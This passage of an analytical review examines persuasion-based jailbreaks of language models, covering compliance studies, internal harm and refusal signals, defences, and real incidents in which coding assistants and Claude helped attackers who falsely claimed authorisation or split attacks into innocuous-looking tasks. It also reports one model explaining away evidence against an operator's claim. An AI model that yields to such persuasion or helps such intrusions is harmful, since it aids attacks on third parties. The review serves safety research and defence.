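The number of tries explains much of the gap. Zeng and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if any of up to 120 prompts worked, while Mazeika and colleagues used only five techniques and reported the share of prompts that worked. If each prompt has a 0.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 120 independent prompts works is 57%, not far below the 68% for Llama 2. If each has a 10.8% chance, at least one of the 120 would almost certainly work.

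The attacker was probably weaker too. Zeng and colleagues hadn't released their trained rewriting model, so Mazeika and colleagues used a version of the attack that gives an ordinary model examples to imitate. To save money, they also replaced the closed models that some attacks relied on with an open one, which they admit can make attacks less effective. On GPT-3.5, their persuasive prompts did worse than plain requests.

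The judges also differed, but this probably doesn't explain the lower rates. The HarmBench judge counts a clear attempt to help even if the answer contains errors, whereas Zeng and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harm score.

HarmBench is more useful for comparing models, because it tested them all with the same kind of attack. Persuasion had identical success rates against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Among the Llama 2 models, it succeeded with 0.7% of prompts at 7 billion parameters, 1.3% at 13 billion and 0.8% at 70 billion. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within any of six model families, but large differences between families. They conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size.

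Some judges can make a capable model look more persuadable than it is. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that a judge should score how useful an answer is as well as whether the model agreed to help, because jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. In the version of this judge that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, a language model records whether the answer was a refusal and rates how convincing and how specific it was. On a judge like this, the average score depends on two things:

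average score = chance that the model complies × usefulness of its answer when it does

Suppose two models each comply with half of all persuasive requests, but the weaker one's answers score 0.4 for usefulness and the stronger one's score 0.8. With refusals scored as 0, their averages would be 0.2 and 0.4, so the stronger model would be more dangerous even though it is no easier to persuade.

### The Wharton experiment

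*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, May 2026) is the most careful measurement of persuasion so far. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The researchers asked for help making six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category. They tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

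A language model scored each answer as a refusal, partial help that left out key details, or full help. Its scores correlated well with those of two human raters (about 0.73). Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (a smaller request comes first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
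| Unity (a shared identity or bond) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (other people do it) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (time or supply is short) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise or similarity) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (a favour to return) | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Unlike the 92% figure from Zeng and colleagues, these compliance rates don't depend on the number of tries, and the controls show how often the models would have complied without persuasion.

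Errors by the judge are unlikely to have created the effect. If the judge's error rates are the same on both types of prompt, the measured rise is the true rise multiplied by the difference between the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. That difference is less than one, so the errors would make persuasion look weaker than it is.

### How far the result carries

The 16-point rise applies to requests that the models sometimes answered even without persuasion. Meincke and colleagues first tried a longer list of substances and chose from those that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This was sensible, because an effect is hard to detect when a request always succeeds or always fails. But it also means that the 35.3% starting rate partly reflects the choice of substances, and there is no reason to expect the same rise for a request about nerve agents.

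Persuasion multiplied the overall odds of compliance (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal) by about 1.9. One way to extrapolate is to assume that the same factor applies to requests a model rarely answers. Persuasion would then raise a 1% compliance rate to only 1.9%.

The factor by which persuasion multiplies the odds of compliance varies widely. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online journal, reports that one appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one substance from 6% to 66%, which multiplies the odds by about 30. A low starting rate therefore doesn't guarantee that persuasion will fail.

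The wording of the prompts also strongly affected compliance. The control prompts concerned the same substances, went to the same models and didn't use the principle being tested, yet average compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the control. This 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking of the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

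For the same reason, the average is less certain than the study's 126,000 conversations make it look. They came from only seven pairs of prompts, repeated with different substances and models. Treating the seven pairs as the sample gives a rough 95% interval of 6 to 26 points. The effect is still real, since the average rose for all seven pairs.

Commitment accounts for a third of the total rise, and its control was the most poorly matched. In the persuasive version, the model had already answered an easier, related question, while the control went straight to the main request. The earlier answer might create something like a commitment, but it also gives the model an example of a helpful answer to continue from. A fairer control would include an earlier answer on an unrelated subject. Excluding the commitment technique, the average rise is about 12 points.

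The effect is also modest compared with that of asking repeatedly. If every control conversation had the same 35.3% chance of success, a user who asked twice without persuasion would get help at least once 58% of the time, slightly more often than someone who asked once with it. The true figure would be lower because the models nearly always refused some requests and often answered others. But for requests that the models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer, a company that limited persuasion but allowed unlimited retries would gain little.

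### Why the pilot doesn't establish a trend

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot, tested the same seven principles on GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers. Over 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. The starting rates in the two studies are similar, but compliance rose by 39 points in the pilot and 16 in the later study. Taken alone, these figures might suggest that newer models are less than half as persuadable.

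Meincke and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller effect. The pilot used a smaller model without reasoning, and some of its conversations asked the model to insult the user, which is an easier request. The second reason is weak. According to Briefly's *These psychological tricks can get LLMs to respond to "forbidden" prompts*, compliance in the pilot rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs. These increases are nearly the same, so leaving out the insults would hardly have changed the result.

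The researchers also rewrote the prompts between the studies. In the insult half of the pilot, the appeal to scarcity raised compliance by 72 points, but the new version raised it by only 9. The newer models may be more resistant, or the new prompt may be less persuasive. The later study also chose its substances more systematically and scored partial help separately, because newer models often hedge.

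Reasoning plausibly helps models resist persuasion. Meincke and colleagues report that the models sometimes recognised attempted flattery in their reasoning, and liking, the principle behind flattery, was one of the weakest. But persuasion still worked, which they take to suggest that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. Neither conclusion is secure, because every model in the main study had reasoning switched on. Testing the same model on the same prompts with reasoning on and off would give a much clearer answer. Even then, the result would depend on what the model had learned to reason about, such as a written safety policy.

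### When the attacker improves too

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues varied the capability of both the attacker and the target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so the models would agree to write attacks, and matched them with 29 targets in more than 600 pairs. They used four kinds of attack, including persuasion, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

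To measure capability, they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were generally harder to break. Success fell quickly once the target outscored the attacker. If a is the attacker's score as a fraction and t is the target's, Panfilov and colleagues define the gap between them as

gap = log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(t ÷ (1 − t))

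and their typical target follows

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

They assume that a human attacker would score 0.898. Their formula then predicts that attacks would succeed on 64% of requests against a target that scores 0.80, 31% against one that scores the same as the human, and 11% against one that scores 0.95. This is the best evidence that ordinary progress makes models harder to jailbreak.

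However, the prediction of safer models depends on the attacker's ability staying fixed. If attackers and targets improve together, the gap stays at zero and the predicted figure stays at 31%. Attackers can also use the latest open models to write their messages, which puts older systems that remain in use at particular risk.

The formula may not describe persuasion well either. For each pair, Panfilov and colleagues used the most successful of the four attacks, and persuasion was weaker overall than PAIR and TAP, although it did better on the most robust targets. Human attackers also learn from experience and reuse a trick on new requests, which the programs in the study couldn't do. The UK AI Security Institute's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. That is consistent with a falling success rate, but not with the idea that people will soon be unable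 to jailbreak capable models.

Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their capability, but later Llama models lost this advantage. Panfilov and colleagues think heavy safety training made the early models robust, and it also made Llama 2 refuse many requests unnecessarily. A developer's choices can evidently raise or lower robustness by more than several years of progress does.

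The study also found that attackers' success was most closely related to their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, though the correlations were high for every subject. This offers some support for the worry about models that understand people, but it concerns how well a model persuades. It isn't evidence that understanding people makes a model easier to persuade.

*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) reports that vulnerability stayed level or rose slightly as models got larger. It attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions, which leads them to adopt an assigned personality more fully. The attack relies on that personality, so the result may reflect the effects of role-play more than those of persuasion in general.

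*IndicSafeEval* also warns that size doesn't solve the problem. Persuasive requests about physical harm, written in four Indian languages, succeeded 46.8% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 46.1% on GPT-4o mini, so a fairly large model can be easy to persuade. But language mattered far more than which of these two models was used, since GPT-4o mini's rate ranged from 34.8% in Hindi to 52.7% in Bengali.

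### What to expect from flagship models

The three models in the Wharton study are their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, so the results may not apply to flagship models. In the OpenAI tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than the cheaper GPT-6 models, which is encouraging. However, those attacks weren't all persuasion, and the GPT-6.2 models that followed were less resistant.

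Flagship models from different companies can behave very differently. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether models would write messages to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as support for radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to do so on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request without a jailbreak. The study measured willingness to persuade others rather than susceptibility to persuasion, but its results are a good reason not to assume that a model will behave safely because it is capable.

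### Where the susceptibility may come from

Meincke and colleagues aren't sure exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they suggest two causes. Models learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and help their relatives. They therefore learn that signs of expertise, past favours or kinship tend to come before agreement. Developers then train the models on feedback from people who prefer polite and cooperative answers, which may reward giving in to social pressure.

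In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) began with a similar hypothesis about human writing and found that persuasive prompts got past the safeguards of several models. Zeng and colleagues note that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web text used for training. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither strongly supports it. A persuasive message may also work by making an innocent purpose seem more likely. The model would then be responding to information, and the social pressure may be incidental.

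*PsychJail* (2026) suggests that human writing can't be the whole explanation. It tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that they were vulnerable to different appeals. Gemma 2 was vulnerable almost only to stories, while Llama 3.1 was vulnerable to stories and logical arguments but resisted emotional appeals. Mistral was vulnerable to the widest range, including appeals to commitment and relationships. If these weaknesses came only from patterns common to human writing, one would expect them to be more alike. Differences in how training text was selected or in later training seem likely to matter, though *PsychJail* treats its psychological profiles of the models as a conjecture that needs further testing.

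Researchers could test the explanation by running the same pairs of prompts on one model at each stage of its training. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't refuse in the usual sense, but they can measure how much probability it gives to a helpful answer. If the effect comes from human writing, the persuasive prompts should already raise that probability at this stage, and if it comes from feedback, most of the effect should appear later. They could also train two copies from the same starting point and reward only one for agreeableness.

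Another useful test would add cues with no social meaning to messages of the same length and tone. If these cues raised compliance as much as appeals to authority or unity, the principles of influence would explain little of the result. Compliance varied widely among the Wharton controls, so this is a real possibility for at least some of the effect.

Where the susceptibility comes from affects what developers should do. If it comes mainly from feedback, they can change what they reward, perhaps with something like the persuasion-balanced training described earlier. If it comes mainly from human writing, it will probably be harder to remove, because models learn much of what makes them useful from the same text. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

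## Does a persuaded model still recognise the harm?

A persuasive message could get a harmful answer out of a language model in two ways. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's locked flat because, he says, a child is crying inside. The model may recognise that break-in instructions are dangerous and give them anyway, or the story may make the request look like an ordinary call for help. In the first case, developers need to repair the link between recognising danger and refusing, but that repair won't help in the second case, because the model hasn't recognised the danger.

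Researchers look for the answer in the model's internal activations. When they write that a model "recognises" harm, they mean its activations differ measurably between harmful and harmless requests, which needn't involve anything like awareness.

### Two explanations for a missing refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account of why safety training fails, and it proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a message in which refusing would conflict with the first two goals. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers much less than the vast range of text a model learns from, so the model may be able to follow a request written in a code that never appeared in its safety training.

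Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests taken from the companies' own red-teaming, and on over 96% of requests when 317 others were included. The researchers counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, regardless of its quality. They also argued that making models larger would fix neither problem, because the conflict lies in what developers reward, and a more capable model has more abilities that safety training can miss.

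Competing objectives seems the better fit for persuasion. Persuasive messages are in plain language, which safety training covers best, and they work by giving the model a reason to help. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also puts claims of a research or educational purpose under this heading. But the fit isn't perfect, because refusal training had evidently not covered the past-tense questions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried, which were also in plain English. Safety training may likewise have missed some kinds of argument that a model can follow.

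If a persuaded model complies because helpfulness outweighs safety, some sign of the harm should remain inside the model. But finding that sign wouldn't establish this cause, because the model could have learned from ordinary text that a request is dangerous without ever learning to refuse requests framed that way.

The written reasoning of newer models seems like an easier place to look, but it can't settle the question alone. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in reasoning, has a category called intent rationalisation, in which a model settles on a charitable view of the user and treats it as permission to proceed. *HarmThoughts* describes this as motivated reasoning, which would fit competing objectives. But a model whose assessment had really changed might write the same reasoning.

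### Measuring where a request falls

The usual method starts with two collections of requests, one harmful and one harmless. Researchers run the model on each and record the activations at a chosen token and layer (a model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations). They average the results for each collection and subtract:

direction = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

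They can then measure how far along this direction a new request falls. If h is its list of activations, one simple measure is

position = (h − harmless average) · direction ÷ (direction · direction)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An average harmless request scores 0 and an average harmful one scores 1. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with a harmless average of (1, 2) and a harmful average of (5, 2). The direction is (4, 0), and a new request at (4, 3) scores 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75, so it lies closer to the harmful requests. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the arithmetic is the same.

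A model's activations group differently depending on the token where they are measured. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole input, after the markers that chat software adds before the model answers. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Even when the model answered a harmful request, the activations at that point resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the input, the activations grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse.

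This suggests that the models have separate signals for harm and refusal. To test what each signal represents, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether various harmless requests could cause harm. Shifting the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. The harm signal therefore affects the model's stated judgement rather than just correlating with it.

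### What persuasion does to the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals for three kinds of jailbreak. Meaningless suffixes and handwritten templates mostly weakened the refusal signal, while the harm signal often stayed high. Persuasion sometimes changed the harm signal itself, so that the model's activations for a harmful request resembled those for harmless ones.

They turned the measurement into a detector called Latent Guard, which takes the averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and scores each new one by

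harm score = average over layers of [ similarity to harmful average − similarity to harmless average ]

It flags any request with a positive score. The table shows how often it flagged prompts that had already jailbroken the model, along with the results of Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, on the persuasive ones.

| Model | Suffixes | Templates | Persuasion | Persuasion, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
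| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 17.8% |

Depending on the model, between 42% and 75% of the successful persuasive prompts still registered as harmful. So both accounts of persuasion seem to be true some of the time. The exact split depends on the detector's threshold, and Zhao and colleagues say that zero may not be the right one.

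Latent Guard defended against persuasion far better than Llama Guard 3 and requires no second model. It also passed 78.5–100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. But those requests came from XSTest, which doesn't focus on honest users who explain their reasons.

The harm score might also fall simply because the prompt contains fewer alarming words. The persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues reword the request as well as arguing for it, and the new wording is usually gentler. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examined whether a probe detects anything beyond the words of a prompt, and concluded that it does so only partly. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

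A fair test would separate the effect of gentler wording from the effect of a plea. Researchers could measure the harm score for the blunt request and for a gentler rewording, each with and without the plea. If the gentler wording lowered the score whether or not the plea was attached, persuasion would have little to do with the drop.

### When the request stays in plain view

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) came close to running one half of this test in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, keeping each harmful request word for word and surrounding it with a false context, such as a security exercise or historical analysis. For each harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put it in the same context.

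The false contexts worked very well. Refusal rates had ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for the plain requests, and fell to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four contexts. Chowdhury and colleagues then compared the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests with and without the context:

share retained = (difference in context · plain difference) ÷ (plain difference · plain difference)

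In the later layers of the three models where the comparison was possible, requests that the models had stopped refusing retained 0.75–0.80 of the difference at the request itself, but only 0.09–0.14 just before the answer began. Requests that the models still refused despite the false context retained 0.26–0.30 at that later point. The harm registered when the models processed the request, but it had much less effect by the time they began to answer.

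This looks like a broken connection, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that persuasion can also change the assessment. The wording may explain part of the disagreement, because Chowdhury and colleagues kept the blunt request and the persuasive prompts didn't. The measures also differ, which matters because a model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones while rating both as safer than before. Suppose a false context moves a harmful request from 1 to 0.4 on the scale described earlier, and its harmless partner from 0 to −0.4. The difference between them is still 0.8, so Chowdhury and colleagues would report that most of it survived. But the harmful request is now closer to the average harmless request than to the average harmful one, so a detector like Latent Guard could miss it.

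The study also provides causal evidence. When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing difference just before the answer, refusals returned, reaching 100% in the most effective settings, though they tested this on the same requests they had used to calculate the correction. In a separate experiment on held-out harmful requests, reversing the effect of one part of the false context, the scenario, raised refusals by 14 to 75 percentage points, depending on the model. It also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points for Llama and 87.4 for Gemma, so the correction made the models more cautious in general rather than restoring their judgement about harm.

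One flaw in the comparison is that Llama and Qwen received a standard system prompt with the plain requests but not with the ones in a false context. Gemma had no system prompt in either case and showed the same pattern, retaining 0.80 of the difference at the request and 0.11 before the answer.

Something similar can happen in models that reason before answering. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the refusal signal while reasoning models worked through harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the signal dropped sharply over the last few tokens of the reasoning, just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The finding concerns harmful requests in general, so it's only indirect evidence about persuasion, but it suggests that the connection between recognising harm and refusing can fail even after many tokens of reasoning.

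### Why the first few words matter so much

The point just before the answer matters because much of safety training seems to act on the first few tokens of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with versions trained only to predict text. When both versions were fed the same harmful answers, their predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

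They also found that a refusal's opening words could produce most of the effect of safety training. The Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When they started its answer with a short apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. This makes sense because the model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help. Training can therefore make a model look safe merely by making it likely to open with a refusal.

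The weakness of this shortcut follows from how a model writes. The probability of a harmful answer is

Pr(compliant opening) × Pr(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 1%, but the model still has a 95% chance of giving the harmful answer after such an opening. The total chance of a harmful answer is about 1%, which looks excellent in a test. If a plea then raises the chance of a compliant opening to 50%, the total rises to about 48%. If training had also lowered the chance of continuing after that opening to 10%, the total would be only 5%.

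Qi and colleagues measured the second term directly by writing the start of a harmful answer and letting the safety-trained Llama 2 continue it. The model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40.

The proposed training teaches a model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. Each example contains a harmful request and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal abruptly follows the beginning of a harmful answer, which is 1 to 100 tokens long. Ordinary training data lack such text because people hardly ever write it. Training on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary requests, cut the figures of 42.1% and 57.0% to 2.8% and 4.5%, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. In a test of general helpfulness, the model won 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%.

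These experiments did not include persuasion. A model trained this way might still accept the plea but stop once the instructions became concrete, which would help because this defence doesn't depend on recognising the argument. Circuit breakers target the same stage of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reported a form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models. So developers can evidently extend the effect of safety training further into an answer.

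### Connecting recognition to refusal

Stopping partway works only if the model recognises that what it is writing is harmful, and there is some evidence that it does. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three attacks, both before the answer and over its first 32 tokens. The attack closest to persuasion was PAIR, which repeatedly rewords a request in fluent language. Successful PAIR prompts produced a low harm signal before the answer, as some persuasive prompts did in Zhao and colleagues' study, but the signal returned once the model began to write. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that the internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful answer went on.

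This is partly expected, because the answer contains the dangerous content without the disguise. The direction that Chua and colleagues used for this stage came from comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may detect harmful text in general. A developer can use the direction either way. PAIR prompts also produced a refusal signal before the answer, yet the model complied, so the signal is not always enough to make the model refuse.

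Chua and colleagues trained the models to produce both signals together. On a harmful request, training minimises

max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

where m is the minimum level they want for each. On a harmless request, it pushes both signals down. They apply the same rule during the answer, and add terms that reward explicit refusals and keep ordinary answers close to the original ones. The table shows the results on persuasive prompts, together with over-refusal on XSTest.

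| Training | Llama: persuasion succeeded | Llama: harmless requests refused | Qwen: persuasion succeeded | Qwen: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5% | 10.9% | 72.8% | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples only | 3.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.5% | 11.3% | 48.3% | 5.7% |
| Harm and refusal coupled | 1.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% |

On Llama, fine-tuning on refusals from the same data already removed nearly all the successful attacks, so the coupling added little protection. Its advantage was that the model refused far fewer harmless requests. On Qwen, the coupling clearly did better than refusal fine-tuning on both measures. The method also scaled reasonably well. Persuasion succeeded less than 1% of the time on the trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen2.5 72B showed the same pattern.

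This is encouraging evidence that repairing the connection helps against persuasion, but Chua and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts and didn't test attackers who knew about the training. They also didn't measure the harm signal for the persuasive prompts, so the explanation for the improvement depends on persuasion being similar to PAIR.

### Signals that an attacker can suppress

Any defence built on a harm signal gives attackers something new to avoid. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. Even the highest-scoring of the 300 fell well below the threshold. The attacker doesn't need to understand the activations, because a search that keeps whatever gets through will tend to find prompts with low scores. This is a good reason to use a probe only alongside other checks,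 as Anthropic's classifiers do.

Probes can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns rather than what makes a request harmful. This is a problem for research as well as for defences, because when a harm score drops as a message becomes persuasive, the model's assessment may have changed, or the measurement may have stopped working on that kind of text.

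The harm signal doesn't always predict behaviour either. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that one persona-based attack on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the signal less than other attacks did, yet succeeded about 97% of the time. Nearly all of these measurements come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outsiders need the weights to record activations. Chua and colleagues measured two larger models, but those are also well behind the current flagships. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same measurements on their own models, and publishing the results for persuasive prompts would help more than another study of Llama.

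Chua and colleagues leave open the case of a model that is "genuinely deceived". If neither the request nor the answer produces a harm signal, there is no signal to connect to a refusal. Such cases are probably rare for nerve agents, since the instructions look dangerous whatever the user said, but they are likely to be common for fraud, since a thief's letter can read just like a real one from a bank.

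## Can a false justification be told from a true one?

Some persuasive messages contain a claim that would make the request acceptable if it were true. A user who asks how to break into a company's server might say that the company has hired him to test it. Security firms do this work every day, and a good model should help them. The model may recognise that the request is dangerous, but whether it should help depends on a fact about the user that it can't observe.

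There is a short argument that no improvement in judgement can solve this. A model's response depends on the text it receives. If a thief copies an honest tester's message word for word, then for any model

Pr(help | this message, claim true) = Pr(help | this message, claim false)

The same limit applies to people. A pharmacist who gets a call from someone claiming to be a doctor can't tell from the call alone whether this is true, so she calls the surgery on a number she already has.

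The usual reply is that few liars imitate an honest request perfectly. They contradict themselves, know too little about the job they claim to have, or ask for help that the job wouldn't require. A model that detects these signs can tell false justifications from true ones better than chance. How much better depends on how differently honest and malicious users behave.

### How much a claim is worth

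Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with breaking into a server, and 5% of them, or 50 people, are malicious. If 90% of the malicious users and 60% of the honest ones say they are professional testers, the claim comes from 45 malicious users and 570 honest ones. The chance that someone who makes it is malicious is

45 ÷ (45 + 570) ≈ 7.3%

So the claim makes a user slightly more suspicious than before, though most people who make it are honest.

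A credential that the user can't just type into the chat is far more informative than a typed claim. Among 950 honest users and 50 malicious ones, if half the honest users hold a credential and 1% of the malicious users can get one, the expected holders are 475 honest users and 0.5 malicious ones.

| Evidence | Malicious users who have it (of 50) | Honest users who have it (of 950) | Chance of malice with it | Chance of malice without it |
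|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a profession | 45 | 570 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Holds the credential | 0.5 | 475 | 0.1% | 9.4% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by a ratio: the share of malicious users who present the evidence, divided by the share of honest users who do. That ratio is 1.5 for the claim and 0.02 for the credential. A more capable model can estimate the ratio more accurately but can't change it.

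Whether 7.3% is too high depends on the harm. Helping everyone who makes the claim means helping about 13 honest people for each malicious one, so it is worthwhile only if a malicious user does less than 13 times as much harm as an honest user does good. With the credential, that figure rises to 950, which is probably enough for most security work but perhaps not for help with a nerve agent.

A claim that works also tends to become weaker evidence. If a model helps anyone who says he is a tester, malicious users will learn to say it, and so will harmless users who are tired of refusals. Once everyone makes the claim, the ratio is 1 and the chance of malice is back at 5%. The credential remains useful evidence as long as it is hard for malicious users to get.

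A claim usually comes with other evidence, though, which the model can use to judge it. Suppose 30% of the malicious users who claim to be testers also ask for something a hired tester would hardly need, such as help with selling the data, while only 1% of the honest ones do. The chance of malice among those who ask for it is about 70%. By refusing them, the model would stop nearly a third of the malicious claimants and wrongly refuse about six honest people. The chance of malice among the remaining claimants would still be 5.3%. The help someone asks for is harder to fake than a job title, because an attacker eventually has to ask for what he wants, but he can split it into requests that look innocent.

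### What attackers' logs contain

Evidence of what attackers write is scarce because they don't usually publish their conversations. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, released an analysis of logs from computers running coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake.

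Talos found that the attackers in the logs usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Some attackers said they owned the target. Others said they were working on a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or playing capture the flag, a contest in which people attack systems built for practice. One fraudster saved a claim of authorisation in the assistant's memory so he didn't have to repeat it each session.

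Some of these claims conflicted with evidence the model already had. One operator wanted to send messages to tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up to his site and that the messages resembled phishing. He answered that the site had once had about 50 million users, and the model withdrew its objection. The datasets' names pointed to other companies, but the model explained this away with a reason the operator hadn't offered. Talos also found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the site had collected people's address books and sent invitations in their names.

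A more careful model could have rejected that claim from the conversation alone, so the argument about perfect copies doesn't excuse the failure. But contradictions may also appear only after the model has helped. Another user said he was testing his home network's protection against floods of traffic, but he seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. As more devices connected, the model began to object and kept objecting, but it had already written the basic attack tool.

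In other conversations, the model asked for proof, such as a link to the bug bounty programme or the written terms of the job. This is better than guessing, because a public programme normally lists the systems that outsiders may test, and a model with web access can check the list. It can't check a document pasted into the chat in the same way. One researcher, whom Talos considered legitimate, gave his assistant a file listing the systems he could and couldn't test and the payment for each kind of flaw. The assistant cooperated throughout, although an attacker could have written the same file.

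The model was also inconsistent about demanding proof. In one set of 64 sessions, it refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other sessions with the same operator, it ran password attacks after a brief claim to own the site.

### The espionage campaign

A much more capable group used the same kind of claim. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

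The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while the operators approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it.

Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part, but the operators also used software that divided each attack into small tasks that look legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password works. Since nobody tried the false claim without dividing the attack, it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

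The operation's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. At its peak, it made several requests per second. A pattern across many requests can contradict a cover story that looks plausible in each one, but here the group had broken into some of its targets before Anthropic detected it.

### Successes without a count of failures

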